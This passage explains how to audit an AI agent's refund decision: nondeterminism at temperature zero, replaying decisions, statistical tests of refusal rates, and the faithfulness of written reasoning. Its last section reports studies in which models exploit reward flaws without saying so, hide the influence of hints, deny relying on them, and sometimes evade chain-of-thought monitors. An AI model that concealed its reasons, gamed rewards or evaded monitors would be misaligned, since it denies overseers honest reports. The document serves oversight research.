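P(token i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

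If "refuse" scores 6, "refund" scores 5, and these are the only options, "refuse" has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round their numbers, and the order in which they add rounded numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

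Because of rounding, the order in which a chip adds numbers can slightly change the result. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many there are. A model's scores can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one is picked, and the model then continues from a different text.

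Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

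They fixed this by rewriting the most important calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the number of requests. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the fix made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement.

Agents make the problem worse because differences build up. If each step has a 1% chance of going differently, independently of the others, a 100-step run has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of differing somewhere. A company that wants exact replay should therefore record the model's version, the software and chip that ran it, and, if the temperature is above zero, the starting value of the random-number generator. A company that rents its model from another can't control most of this, and the provider may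 withdraw the model.

### Replaying a decision and probing it

When the shop replays the refund decision, it must not send the customer a second email, so it disconnects the tools and gives the model the results stored in the record. This also recreates the original conditions, even if the order or the help page has changed since 4 May.

The shop can also reuse the model's stored outputs, but this checks only the surrounding software, for example whether it lets a refusal through without approval. To find out whether the model would still refuse, the shop has to run it again on the stored input. If the software doesn't guarantee identical results, a different answer doesn't show that the record is false.

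When an investigator probes a random system, one run of each version proves little. The investigator has to run each version many times and compare how often the outcome occurs. Suppose the investigator reruns step 5 with the recorded settings and gets these results:

| Version of the case | Runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 100 | 92 |
| Page on faulty goods added to step 4 | 100 | 11 |
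| Customer's name changed | 100 | 86 |

Adding the missing page lowers the refusal rate by 81 percentage points, so the failed search largely explains the outcome. The name is less clear. The 6-point difference could be chance, and the investigator can estimate how much chance alone contributes. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

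√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

The standard error of the difference is √(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.86 × 0.14/100), or 4.4 points. The 95% range extends about twice that far on either side of the 6-point difference, from −3 to 15 points, and includes zero. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the range would be 3 to 9 points, which would be good evidence that the name matters.

That would be evidence of how the agent treats such cases in general. It couldn't show that this customer would have received a refund under the other name, since the agent also refused 86% of the time with that name. The general tendency may be what counts for a discrimination claim, but a customer who wants to know why the agent refused them gets only a probability.

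Setting the temperature to zero and using software that guarantees identical results would remove the randomness, but the result might then depend on something trivial, such as whether the message begins with "Hi" or "Hello". The investigator should still test many versions that differ in such details.

Stored results are also not enough once the agent leaves the recorded path. If the investigator restarts from step 2 and the agent searches for "faulty goods" instead, the record contains no result for that search. The shop would need a copy of all its help pages as they were on 4 May. Nobody can store everything that an agent browsing the open web might have looked at, so the investigator has to rerun single steps or build an imperfect simulation.

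### Written reasoning as evidence of reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a record could store that text as the reason for the decision. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the text, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid keeping it. Several providers also return only a summary of the reasoning.

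The more basic question is whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put a hint into a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether it mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

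In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and found that the models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

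These results are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their pairs, most of which probably contained nothing to hide. Chen and colleagues' figure is more relevant to an investigator who suspects an improper influence and needs to know how often the reasoning would reveal one.

Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their answers were usually informative but sometimes misleading. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden asked models directly about hints like those in Anthropic's experiment. The models denied relying on the hints even when experiments showed that they had.

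Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had trouble hiding a harmful plan if it was so complicated that they had to write it out. Using a professor's hint or a customer's name takes no working out, so a model can do it without writing anything about it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve even hard problems without visible reasoning.

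A shop should therefore keep the reasoning if it can, labelled as model output and stored separately from the record of the agent's actions. If the reasoning at step 5 mentions the 30-day limit, the investigator can test that factor by adding the page on faulty goods and running the case again. The investigator still has to run the case with a different customer name, even if the reasoning never mentions the name.
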